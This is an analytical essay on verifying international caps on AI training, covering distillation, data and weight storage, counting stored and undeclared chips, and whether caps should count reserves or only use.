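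Accusations of distillation are hard to check. The blogger ignacyr reports in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* that a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling its Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 but published no proof. Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were not enough to train such a model.

Distillation mainly helps a party catch up with an existing model, and would be less useful for building a model more capable than any existing one. Stored outputs would matter most if an agreement withdrew the strongest models from use, because anyone who had saved enough of those models' answers could use them to recover some of the lost capabilities. A billion answers of 1,000 tokens each would take up about four terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

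### Why a cap on data would fail

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher call chips convenient to regulate because they are detectable in large numbers, essential for advanced training, easy to count and made by few companies. General training data have almost none of these properties. Twenty trillion tokens would take up about 80 terabytes and could fit in a backpack. The owner could hand inspectors one copy and keep another, and anyone with an internet connection can collect more.

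Counting the data would be difficult even if every owner cooperated, because text has no standard unit like the H100 for chips. In the experiment on Patel's website, a large and varied collection called the Pile did much worse than the far smaller OpenWebText. The experimenters expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger runs, and it might also do better on a test that covered more than English general knowledge. A counting rule would have to assign each collection a value, but the right value would depend on the size of the model and what its developer wanted it to do.

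A limit on volume wouldn't set a limit on training either. A common approximation is:

training FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

Suppose an agreement let each party store one trillion tokens. A developer could train a model with one trillion weights on those tokens 17 times and reach 10^26 FLOP. The model would probably learn less from each repetition than from new text, so the cap would have some effect. But the developer could also generate new text with permitted inference and delete it after use to stay under the storage limit.

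Some writers still think data deserve more attention. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises controls based only on computing and argues that governments keep using them partly because they fit existing export licensing methods. It also notes that the scholar Ben Buchanan considered data "overvalued and overhyped" as a choke point. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) rejects the idea that the largest models create most of the risk and argues for focusing on the combination of data and models. That is a good argument for controlling particular dangerous datasets, but it does not provide a way to count ordinary text.

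### Reviewing the data that go into a run

An agreement could let inspectors check what parties use and ignore what they store. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on research. One is to require developers to log their training data so that inspectors can review it. Scher is also the first author of the MIRI treaty draft, which restricts research as well as computing.

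Inspectors reviewing the logged data would first confirm that it was the data used to train the model. Researchers have proposed methods for this, but Scher says they need more work before anyone can rely on them. Inspectors would then check the confirmed data against the rules. If an agreement limited synthetic data, for example, they could run software that tries to detect AI-written text. Developers already filter their own training data, for instance to remove images of child abuse, but outsiders don't usually verify the filtering.

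The rules would be hard to write, because nobody has a clear definition of a prohibited improvement in data. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may write it or the subjects it covers. Another idea in the paper is to cap computer code at 5% of training tokens and also set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability, to prevent models from becoming good enough to automate AI research.

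A rule about proportions is easier to verify than a complete ban. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think inspectors could verify a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break that rule with a small amount of computing. Inspectors might therefore enforce the 5% limit on code reasonably well, but they would find it much harder to prove that a developer had never used one small forbidden dataset.

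Review also covers only chips that inspectors already monitor, so it would miss a model that Country B trained in a secret hall. B would not need a large hall to improve its data, since one H100 at 40% utilisation can complete a run of 10^19 FLOP, the largest size in the experiment on Patel's website, in about seven hours. B could use a few unmonitored chips to find out which data work best, then keep the results until it decided to break the agreement.

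### Hazardous biological data

Some data are scarce because each measurement takes laboratory work and expertise. In biology, they can also be dangerous, since a model might learn from them how to make a virus spread more easily. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels of control:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
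|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or avoid detection | Only for people with a verified identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Only for approved uses |
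| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Only after advance screening |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a secure computing environment. They would bring their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, they could not take its weights out, because the weights could be used to smuggle out what the data contain. An independent board would set the rules, and scientists could appeal its decisions. The restrictions would be lifted for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because fast sharing would then save lives.

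The proposal covers only newly created data, like a fissile material treaty that covers future production but not existing stocks. There is little alternative for data that has already been published. The proposal could still do a lot of good if nobody has made the most dangerous measurements yet.

Evidence that withholding data works is encouraging but incomplete. Developers left viral data out of two large biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and both did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tests in which people recovered hazardous abilities from ESM3. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to revise their levels if models can learn the same things from more ordinary data.

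Similar controls could apply to text. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends removing the most hazardous category from training data and giving verified scientists access to a less hazardous one. All these controls restrict who can get a small number of datasets, so they don't require anyone to add up stored data. Restricting access is feasible because few laboratories produce these datasets.

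### Saved weights

A developer saves copies of a model's weights throughout training and can resume from any of them. If Country A stopped a run of 10^26 FLOP at 90%, its 10,000 chips could finish the remaining 10% in 29 days. The weights also preserve the benefit of earlier experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases its conclusion on the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). If the final run uses less than half of the research computing, a saved model represents more than twice the computing used in that run.

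Reusing weights trained lawfully under a cap saves a party only a limited amount of computing. If the dangerous level is ten times the limit, a model trained right up to the limit supplies at most 10% of the computing needed to reach it. A wide gap between the limit and the dangerous level therefore also makes saved weights less useful. Models trained before the cap began are a harder problem. GPT-6 Astra's training, for example, probably went far beyond the MIRI draft's limit, and its weights would still exist when the treaty took effect.

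The MIRI draft partly allows for this by banning further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new one. But this lower limit makes the draft's exemption for 16 H100s less safe, because they could reach it in only six months at 40% utilisation, or in 73 days on the draft's own assumptions. The draft's memory limit gives some protection. However, methods that adjust only a small part of a model need much less memory, though they may also achieve less.

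Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, which is an obstacle to the obvious solution of deleting the strongest models. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many more along the way, so inspectors who watched a developer erase one copy would learn little about the others. Tamper-proof logs might not help, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer would be best placed to do so.

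An honest government could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it. For a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett therefore recommends watching for attempts to smuggle out the weights as well as monitoring inference, but warns that even this may come too late. A model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so a hidden copy could be useful to a party with almost no hidden hardware.

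Deletion would also achieve little while open models remain available. If open models are four months behind the frontier, rather than the six to eight assumed in the proposal for a pause defined by breakout time, deletion would set a determined party back by only about four months. Models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Removing only the dangerous knowledge from a model would be less drastic than deleting it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), current techniques for this are insufficient and better ones are one to five years away. Even those would not affect copies of the original weights.

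### Lowering the chip limit instead

Inspectors can't count most data or confirm that weights have been deleted, so the best response is to assume that parties have them and allow fewer chips. The table shows how far stored data or weights could lower the earlier limit for a one-year breakout, again with 30 days of preparation.

| What the party has stored | Operations still needed | Running time on 10,000 chips | Chips allowed for a one-year breakout |
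|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that helps | 10^26 | 289 days | 8,600 |
| Synthetic data that save a factor of 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 58 days | 1,700 |
| A model 90% of the way through training | 10^25 | 29 days | 860 |
| Answers from a stronger model, with DistilBERT's saving | 3 × 10^24 | 9 days | 260 |

The savings for synthetic data and distillation come from small models, so the true limits could be well above those in the table. Negotiators also cannot simply multiply the factors, because better text helps a party less if it is resuming a nearly finished model. If they already lower the limit each year at the historical rate of progress, they should not lower it again for improvements in public data that the rate already includes.

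A stricter assumption should apply to weights than to data. The MIRI draft counts broken chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and the same rule could apply to weights. Every model would count as stored from the day its developer trained it, and would stay on the register permanently because nobody can certify deletion. The authority would need a record of which large models each party had trained, but would not have to search for copies. Developers' accounts and data centre records should make the biggest models hard to hide.

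Negotiators could then set a different chip limit for each party, according to the models on its record. This would be more accurate, but American companies have trained most of the strongest models, so the United States would have to accept fewer chips than countries that had trained no models. A common limit, based on the best model that any party might have obtained, would be easier to agree on. It would also account for the possibility of stolen models, but it would restrict countries that have no such model.

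Dangerous kinds of data can also justify a lower limit on training runs. The revoked US executive order set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An authority that reviews training data could similarly set a lower cap for runs that use hazardous data, without limiting how much ordinary text anyone keeps.

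## Can inspectors count chips that are switched off, stored or undeclared?

A lower chip limit is useful only if each party can find out how many chips the others have. Suppose Country B declares its warehouse of 90,000 crated chips. Country A will want to know whether the crates contain 90,000 chips, whether the chips stay unused, and whether B has a second warehouse. Inspectors could check and monitor the crates with methods that mostly exist already. Finding a second warehouse is much harder, although inspectors can use production records to estimate the most chips it could hold.

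### Checking a declared stock

Inspectors would start by comparing B's register of serial numbers with what is in the warehouse. They could check a random sample instead of opening every crate. If 900 of the 90,000 chips were missing, checking 300 serial numbers would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Small shortfalls take far more work to detect. If only 16 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 15,400 serial numbers to have the same chance.

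A serial number on a crate doesn't prove that a working chip is inside. Inspectors could get better evidence by plugging some of the sampled chips into a test machine and checking their identity. Nvidia builds secret keys into each H100 at the factory, and the chip can use them to prove its identity when it is powered on, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

Seals and cameras keep the count valid between inspections. A seal shows if someone has opened a crate, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. The International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

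The table shows which methods work on unused chips. The last column mostly follows Ansari's ratings of 20 ways to govern AI hardware. "Soon" means a method needs engineering work but no basic research.

| Method | Chip in a crate | Installed chip, switched off | When it could be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit and count | Works | Works | Now |
| Register of serial numbers | Works if inspectors check it | Works if inspectors check it | Soon |
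| Seals and cameras | Work | Work | Now |
| Power measurement | Tells inspectors nothing | Reveals when someone switches on many chips | Now, for large changes |
| Location report from the chip | Doesn't work | Doesn't work | Soon, using software |
| Secure counter of operations on the chip | Could show later whether anyone had used it | Could show later whether anyone had used it | After years of development |

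Low-tech methods work best here because they don't require the chip to be running. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, including at chip storage sites. Its main drawback is the labour it takes.

Location reporting gets more attention, but it works only when the chip has power and a network connection. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 km away. Several servers together can narrow the chip's location to a general area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

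A crated chip can't respond to a location check, but a missing response could also mean that the chip is broken or somewhere it shouldn't be. Location reports would therefore help confirm where working chips are, but inspectors would still have to check the rest in person. The reports also depend on keeping the chip's secret key safe, and today's chips may not protect it from a determined government. A US proposal called the Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced American chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. It is meant to prevent smuggling, which is usually done by traders rather than states.

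### Keeping chips switched off

The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Checking that the chips stay off is fairly easy at a large site. At a kilowatt per chip, 100,000 H100s would draw around 100 megawatts when busy and almost nothing when switched off, so a trustworthy meter on the power supply would show the difference immediately.

Power use is a less reliable sign that chips have been switched on when a hall is partly in use. If half the chips were running inference, the site would already draw about 50 megawatts, and switching on another 100 chips would add only 0.2%. Ordinary changes in demand could easily exceed this. An agreement should therefore require switched-off chips to be kept in separate halls with their own power supply.

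How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly the chips could be put to use. A hall of 100,000 installed chips could exceed the draft's training limit in about seven hours, so monthly visits would be useless without cameras and meters that report continuously. Country B's crated chips would first need a new hall, which would take at least four months to build. If inspectors visited every month and found crates missing, Country A would still have about three months to respond. If B already had an empty hall with power and networking, the crates would need closer supervision too.

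### Checking what busy chips are doing

Verifying that a chip is doing only permitted work is much harder than verifying that it is off. Power use and network traffic give some indication of what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody in those data centres was trying to fool it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that indirect methods are hard to make reliable against a determined opponent, especially as algorithms improve and training across several sites becomes easier.

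Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group would have fast connections, but each group's link to the outside would carry only enough data for users' questions and answers, much less than groups normally need to exchange to train a model together. The equipment would need only minor changes, but better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the restriction.

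Inspectors could also account for every chip's time. Over a 90-day reporting period, a site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 3.2% of the total. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to prove what the chips were doing nearly 97% of the time. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

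In this calculation, a chip that was off for a month counts the same as one doing undeclared work, unless someone verified that it was off. At the site in the example, leaving 4% of the chips idle without proof would be enough to make the accounts fail. An operator that normally has some idle chips would therefore have a good reason to accept meters and seals.

Experts disagree about how much of this is possible now. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data centre computations could not be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort, including installing special verification hardware and building a data centre that all parties had checked. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that treaties would have to cover secret military uses of AI without exposing secrets. Scher and colleagues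 are more hopeful because their draft relies on inspectors and shutdowns until better technology exists, though this could leave a lot of useful hardware switched off in the early years.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and list 15 kinds of measure for controlling monitored chips, 11 for new chips and only 8 for finding undeclared ones. Two of the eight proposals contain no measures for finding undeclared chips.

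This imbalance matters because Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known chips as the number needed for a violation falls. Small data centres are harder to find than large ones, but inspectors can monitor a known chip in a cluster of any size. However, Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in monitoring rests partly on the assumption that the full set of inspections, sensors and shutdowns is technically sufficient, and nobody has tried it.

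Much information about large sites is already public. Epoch AI's database of data centres covered 15% of the world's AI chips at the time of the study and has since reached an estimated 44%. It includes only large, visible facilities, so the chips it leaves out are not necessarily hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment and power use start to resemble those of ordinary commercial buildings. If a state is hiding its data centres, outsiders can't rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

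The figure of 10,000 rests on limited evidence. It comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which software recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in published research.

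Whether a limit of about 10,000 chips is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest threshold in three days and the highest in about eight years. Even 1,000 H100s would reach the lowest in a month. A strict ban therefore requires a much better search than a loose one, and better algorithms will make any fixed ban harder to enforce.

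Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect authorities to register sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years, although the draft gives governments only 120 days to locate all of them. The timetable relies on governments searching their own territory using sales records, interviews and legal powers. That might work well for finding chips a company failed to report, but it would work badly if the government itself owned them.

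### A warehouse draws no power

Almost all the signs that reveal a hidden data centre come from running it. Stored chips use no electricity and produce no heat, so Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for data centres can't be applied to warehouses. From above, a warehouse holding Country B's 90,000 chips could look the same as one holding furniture. No published research appears to establish how large a stockpile would have to be before outsiders could expect to find it, and it may be that no stockpile is large enough.

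The chips are also harmless until someone installs them. Country B would need a hall with about 90 megawatts of power to use them all in one place. Satellites can easily find a site of that size, so Country A might notice the construction even if it never found the warehouse. Smaller reserves offer less warning because the halls they require are harder to recognise.

There is also no warning if a suitable hall already exists. An agreement could address this by requiring inspectors to record the power and cooling available at each declared site as well as the number of chips. If a hall could support 100,000 chips but held only 10,000, the owner would have to explain the difference. The reason might be innocent, such as late deliveries, but other governments would still know where undeclared chips could go.

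People may be a better source of information than satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Someone has to order, transport, insure and guard a large stock of chips. But a warehouse needs fewer staff than a data centre, and some may not know what is in the crates. Inspectors can quickly confirm or rule out a tip by visiting the site, provided the agreement lets them inspect undeclared sites at short notice.

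### Counting what is missing

Production records can help even when nobody knows where to look. About 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. If inspectors know how many chips these companies have made, they can subtract the ones they can account for:

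unaccounted chips = produced − retired − declared

Here a retired chip is one that no longer works or no longer exists. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | ± 50,000 |
| Retired | 100,000 | ± 20,000 |
| Declared and counted | 880,000 | ± 9,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 20,000 | ± 79,000 |

The accounts balance to within 2%, but if all the errors went in the worst direction, 99,000 chips would be missing, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about a month. If the errors were independent, they would probably partly cancel out, and a more realistic maximum would be about 75,000. The number of missing chips could also be zero. The calculation can't show that anyone is cheating, but it does rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 chips, which satellites could not do.

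Most of the uncertainty comes from the production figure. A one-year breakout time for a run of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 8,600 chips. To rule out a hidden stock of that size, inspectors would need production records accurate to within 0.9%, even if every other number were perfect and the accounts balanced exactly. Outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's sales figures, are far less accurate than that.

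The manufacturers' records should be far more accurate, because chips come in whole numbers and companies keep track of what they sell. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. They argue that even secret government programmes probably got their chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors could also check the total against memory production. If every chip used eight stacks of memory, a million chips would need eight million stacks, and a large difference between the two records would need explaining.

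Smuggling doesn't affect a worldwide calculation, because a smuggled chip still appears in the production total and remains unaccounted for until someone declares it. A separate calculation for each country would also need reliable trade records, which smugglers avoid leaving. Governments can therefore learn from the worldwide calculation how many chips are missing, but not who has them. For chips made in China, other governments would also have to rely on Chinese factory records, unless inspectors could examine the factories.

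An owner who threw chips away three years ago may have no proof, so on paper those chips look the same as hidden ones. The MIRI draft would prevent this problem from growing by counting broken chips until inspectors certify their destruction. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners a reason to hand them in.

Koopmanschap and Barten make a rougher version of the calculation for the real world. They expect that investigators couldn't trace roughly one million chips to an owner, and they use that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a chip with a known owner can still be in an undeclared place, so knowing who bought a chip is much less useful than having an inspector find it where it is registered.

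### Why the percentage can mislead

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world total. For example, 100,000 missing H100s would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, whether they were 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million or 0.2% of a stock of 50 million. Scher and colleagues are responding to the argument some people make that an agreement can ignore existing chips and monitor only new ones, since new production will soon make the old stock look insignificant.

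This argument is convincing for an agreement that bans a particular result, because the party needs only enough chips to achieve that result. The share matters more in a race between countries that are allowed to keep developing AI, because 100,000 chips would give a smaller advantage against a rival with ten million than against one with 200,000.

Growth also makes the production calculation less useful if its percentage error stays the same. A 5% error is one million chips in a stock of 20 million and 2.5 million in a stock of 50 million. Tracking each new chip from the factory to a declared site would stop this uncertainty from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if such tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began.

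Better algorithms would make the chips missing on that first day more dangerous, even as their share of the world's stock fell.

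## Should a cap count what could be used, or only what is used?

Inspectors can count a declared stockpile fairly well, so whether a cap should include it depends mainly on the benefits and drawbacks of counting it. The case for counting rests on three claims: reserves shorten breakout time, rival governments respond to what a country could do rather than what it promises, and a cap that exempts reserves rewards building them. All three are at least partly true, but each faces an objection that affects how a counting rule should work.

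### Useful chips and spare chips

The reserve chips that shorten breakout time most are usually running inference, which few people want to ban. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say any slowdown should move resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to the wider use of existing AI. One of their tests is whether a policy slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and a tight limit on total holdings would fail it.

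Even people who want much stricter limits accept part of this objection. Barnett expects it to become harder to win support for restraint as the economy, the armed forces and ordinary people come to depend on AI, and would ideally let inference on existing models continue. But useful inference chips are no less able to train models. Their usefulness is a poor reason to leave them out of the count, though it is a reason to set a higher limit or to restrict what the chips can do.

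Owners also need spare chips to keep a service reliable, and a cap that counted every spare could lead to more breakdowns. Exempting a small percentage of chips would give large owners far too many spares, although it could reduce this risk. With a 5% exemption, a company with 10,000 chips could keep 500 spares, which would need almost 16 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. Google, which had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could keep 250,000 and perform the same number of operations in 12 days. It would be safer to count the spares and set the cap high enough to leave room for them.

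### Why monitoring might not be enough

Governments have good reason to look at what a rival could do, because it can change its promises in a day but needs months to build a data centre. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declaration of chips partly for this reason. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Still, the research on nuclear latency suggests that rivals care about whether a country seems to be racing as well as what it could do.

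If inspectors can show every day that a reserve is unused, the other parties may not need to limit its size. This is the best argument for capping only use, but it holds only while the inspectors are there. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. They rely on export controls, diplomacy and sanctions to deal with open violations, and then on stronger measures to disrupt the violator's project.

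Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the threat of cyberattacks or physical attacks may have to back up an agreement in case a country expels the inspectors. He suggests that countries could build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. The timing supports his view, because a country with 100,000 ready chips needs 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and sanctions seldom change a government's mind in a month. Without a limit on capacity, the other parties might have to choose between an attack and doing nothing. If the country had fewer chips, the run would take longer, and they could try milder measures first.

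Chip monitoring also reveals little about progress in algorithms. Carlsmith assumes nearly the same rate of progress as Scher and colleagues. He calculates that, at this rate, a party with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause and thinks an agreement based on computing power could hold for a few years, but he is much less sure about decades.

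### Stockpiling before a cap

Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban on advanced AI development might stockpile computing power beforehand, to keep unmonitored AI capabilities after the ban begins. Many governments could afford this, since 100,000 H100s at $30,000 to $40,000 each would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Under a cap that counted only the computing power in use, the stockpile would be legal, so its owner would not have to hide it.

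Counting the stockpile removes that reward but gives the owner a reason to hide the chips. Barnett sees military data centres as a particular problem, because states may refuse to let anyone track the chips inside them. A rival would then have to guess how many chips there were, even if the owner had been honest about everything else.

The most useful measures against early stockpiling would start before anyone agrees on a cap. Barnett recommends that governments require AI developers to report their hardware stockpiles, look for other stockpiles at home and abroad, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. Reports from before the negotiations would give inspectors a baseline that owners had less reason to falsify, and would involve little wasted effort if a cap never came.

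Counting stored chips could also encourage owners to install the ones they declare. If a stored chip takes up as much of a company's allowance as a running one, the company has a reason to install it and find customers for it. The total stays the same, but an installed chip can be switched to a forbidden run much faster than a stored one. The problem is milder than under use-it-or-lose-it rules, because a company keeps its allowance even if it leaves a chip idle. Most companies want to run their chips anyway, so the effect would be larger for governments, which might otherwise have left a reserve in storage.

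### Dismantling the chips

Scher and colleagues raise a harder objection to their own treaty, that letting AI chips exist at all is too risky. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they choose monitoring and enforcement instead.

Scher and colleagues describe the treaty as a compromise between what would work and what governments might accept, and admit it may not strike the best balance. Keeping the chips preserves a great deal of value, because 20 million H100-equivalents could earn up to $350 billion a year at $2 an hour each.

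Dismantling would also miss any chips that inspectors had not found. If Country B hid 10,000 H100s while everyone else destroyed theirs, it could still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 289 days, and it would own the largest stock in the world. Governments would need to be confident that they had found almost every chip before they gave up their own, which is a good reason to begin with monitoring even if dismantling is the eventual aim.

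The MIRI draft takes a middle course by requiring that chips be switched off under inspection when nobody can verify their use. Barnett considers this a last resort because owners would lose the income from inference. But owners could restart the chips much faster than anyone could rebuild a dismantled industry, so switching off makes sense for a short pause. Over a ten-year pause, it would provide little of the protection of dismantling at most of the cost.

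Keeping the chips is reasonable if governments would act within weeks of a violation. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that they would but give no evidence, and governments often take longer than that to agree on sanctions. They also warn that the treaty depends on dangerous AI continuing to need a lot of computing power. They think it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but could become inadequate if governments waited.

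### Would matched reserves steady an agreement?

If a cap counts reserves, the parties have to decide how much each may hold. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Equal reserves would meet that demand, but five American companies owned over 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while China had fewer than 3 million, even counting smuggled chips. To match China's total, those companies would have to give up at least 11 million H100-equivalents.

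Equal reserves could make cheating pointless, but larger reserves leave less time to stop it. Suppose Countries A and B each have 100,000 ready chips, B starts a forbidden run, and A notices ten days later and starts its own. B finishes on day 29 and A on day 39. If each had only 10,000 chips, B would finish on day 289 and A on day 299. B's lead is ten days either way, which may be too short to be worth the trouble. But A has 19 days to stop B after noticing the run if both hold the larger reserves, compared with 279 days if both hold the smaller ones.

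A's own run is also a strange defence if the danger is that nobody can control the resulting AI, because a second run adds to that danger. Matching would deter a government that wants an advantage over its rival, but it would do much less to deter one that wants the model whether or not its rival has one.

Whether equal reserves lead to a race depends partly on what each government thinks the other will do. Carlsmith argues that AI competition may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, the more common comparison, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It has a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but may well prefer to hold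 back if the rival holds back.

Combining Carlsmith's probabilities with some invented values shows how fragile this restraint could be. Suppose B's government values leading the world at 1, sharing power with A at 0.6, a world led by A at 0.2, and extinction at 0.

| Outcome | Chance that humanity survives | Value to B if it does | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 90% | 0.6 | 0.54 |
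| B finishes first | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| A finishes first | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 |

B prefers mutual restraint, but only slightly. If B had the larger reserve and was sure to win any race, it would do better to start a run if it thought A was more than 9% likely to start one. With matched reserves and an even chance of winning, that threshold would rise to 16%. If B minded A's leadership less, valuing it at 0.5 and shared power at 0.75, the two thresholds would be 37% and 54%.

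Matching therefore makes the agreement slightly more stable in this example, but B's suspicion and its dislike of A's leadership both matter more. Good monitoring helps by reducing that suspicion. Scher and colleagues also warn that leaders may one day weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that doesn't believe in the extinction risk might rush whatever the other side did and however reserves were arranged.

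### Does a training cap store up a jump?

A cap on training runs lets chips accumulate, and critics of a pause have long argued that AI would leap forward when the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) identifies two conditions for such a leap. First, the cap has to end suddenly or somebody has to evade it. Second, developers have to be able to catch up to where they would have been without it.

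According to the article, developers probably could not catch up completely after a pause, because they would miss what they learn from each run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. A pause would also interrupt the flow of revenue, investment and skilled staff that successful models bring in, which helps to produce the next model.

Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* listed a sudden leap in capability among the dangers of a pause. A critic in the discussion of the essay agreed that a leap would be more likely if developers stopped for a while and governments then removed every limit, but said that nobody was advocating this. Belrose was even more worried about the power needed to enforce a global pause, and put the chance that a successful one would lead to tyranny at roughly 30% to 40%. That is a personal estimate,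 but the concern is stronger for a cap that requires inspectors to look for every unused chip.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 and published later, says that people use "overhang" for different arguments. Some claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful, and others only that it would make a pause less helpful than it seems. The essay also treats the chip shortage of the time as strong evidence against a sudden jump to superintelligence after a pause. One reader thought the shortage was evidence for such a jump. If Nvidia released three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power at the end. The shortage could limit how many chips developers bought, but each chip would still be faster.

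Other technologies provide little support for the idea of a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which something external stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which rose steadily until 1939 and then made little progress until 1963, at first because of the war. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once record-seekers could get them, the record rose rapidly for two years. It didn't quite return to the old trend, and then it stalled again.

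The other candidates were weaker. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up rapidly, but the pause came from a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that producers had become much more efficient in the meantime. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation could cut construction costs to a tenth. AI Impacts calculates that they should expect a millionfold fall if removing the regulations would bring costs down to where the 1960s trend would have taken them.

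Readers proposed another case in the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restricted warships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built an enormous carrier fleet in the Second World War. One reader calculated that the fleet grew about eightfold, counting a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. The article's author found a similar pattern in tonnage data for the US Navy, and perhaps the Italian Navy, but not for those of the other great powers. He considered the data unreliable, partly because they didn't separate ships in service from ships in reserve. The war is also a simpler explanation for the American growth.

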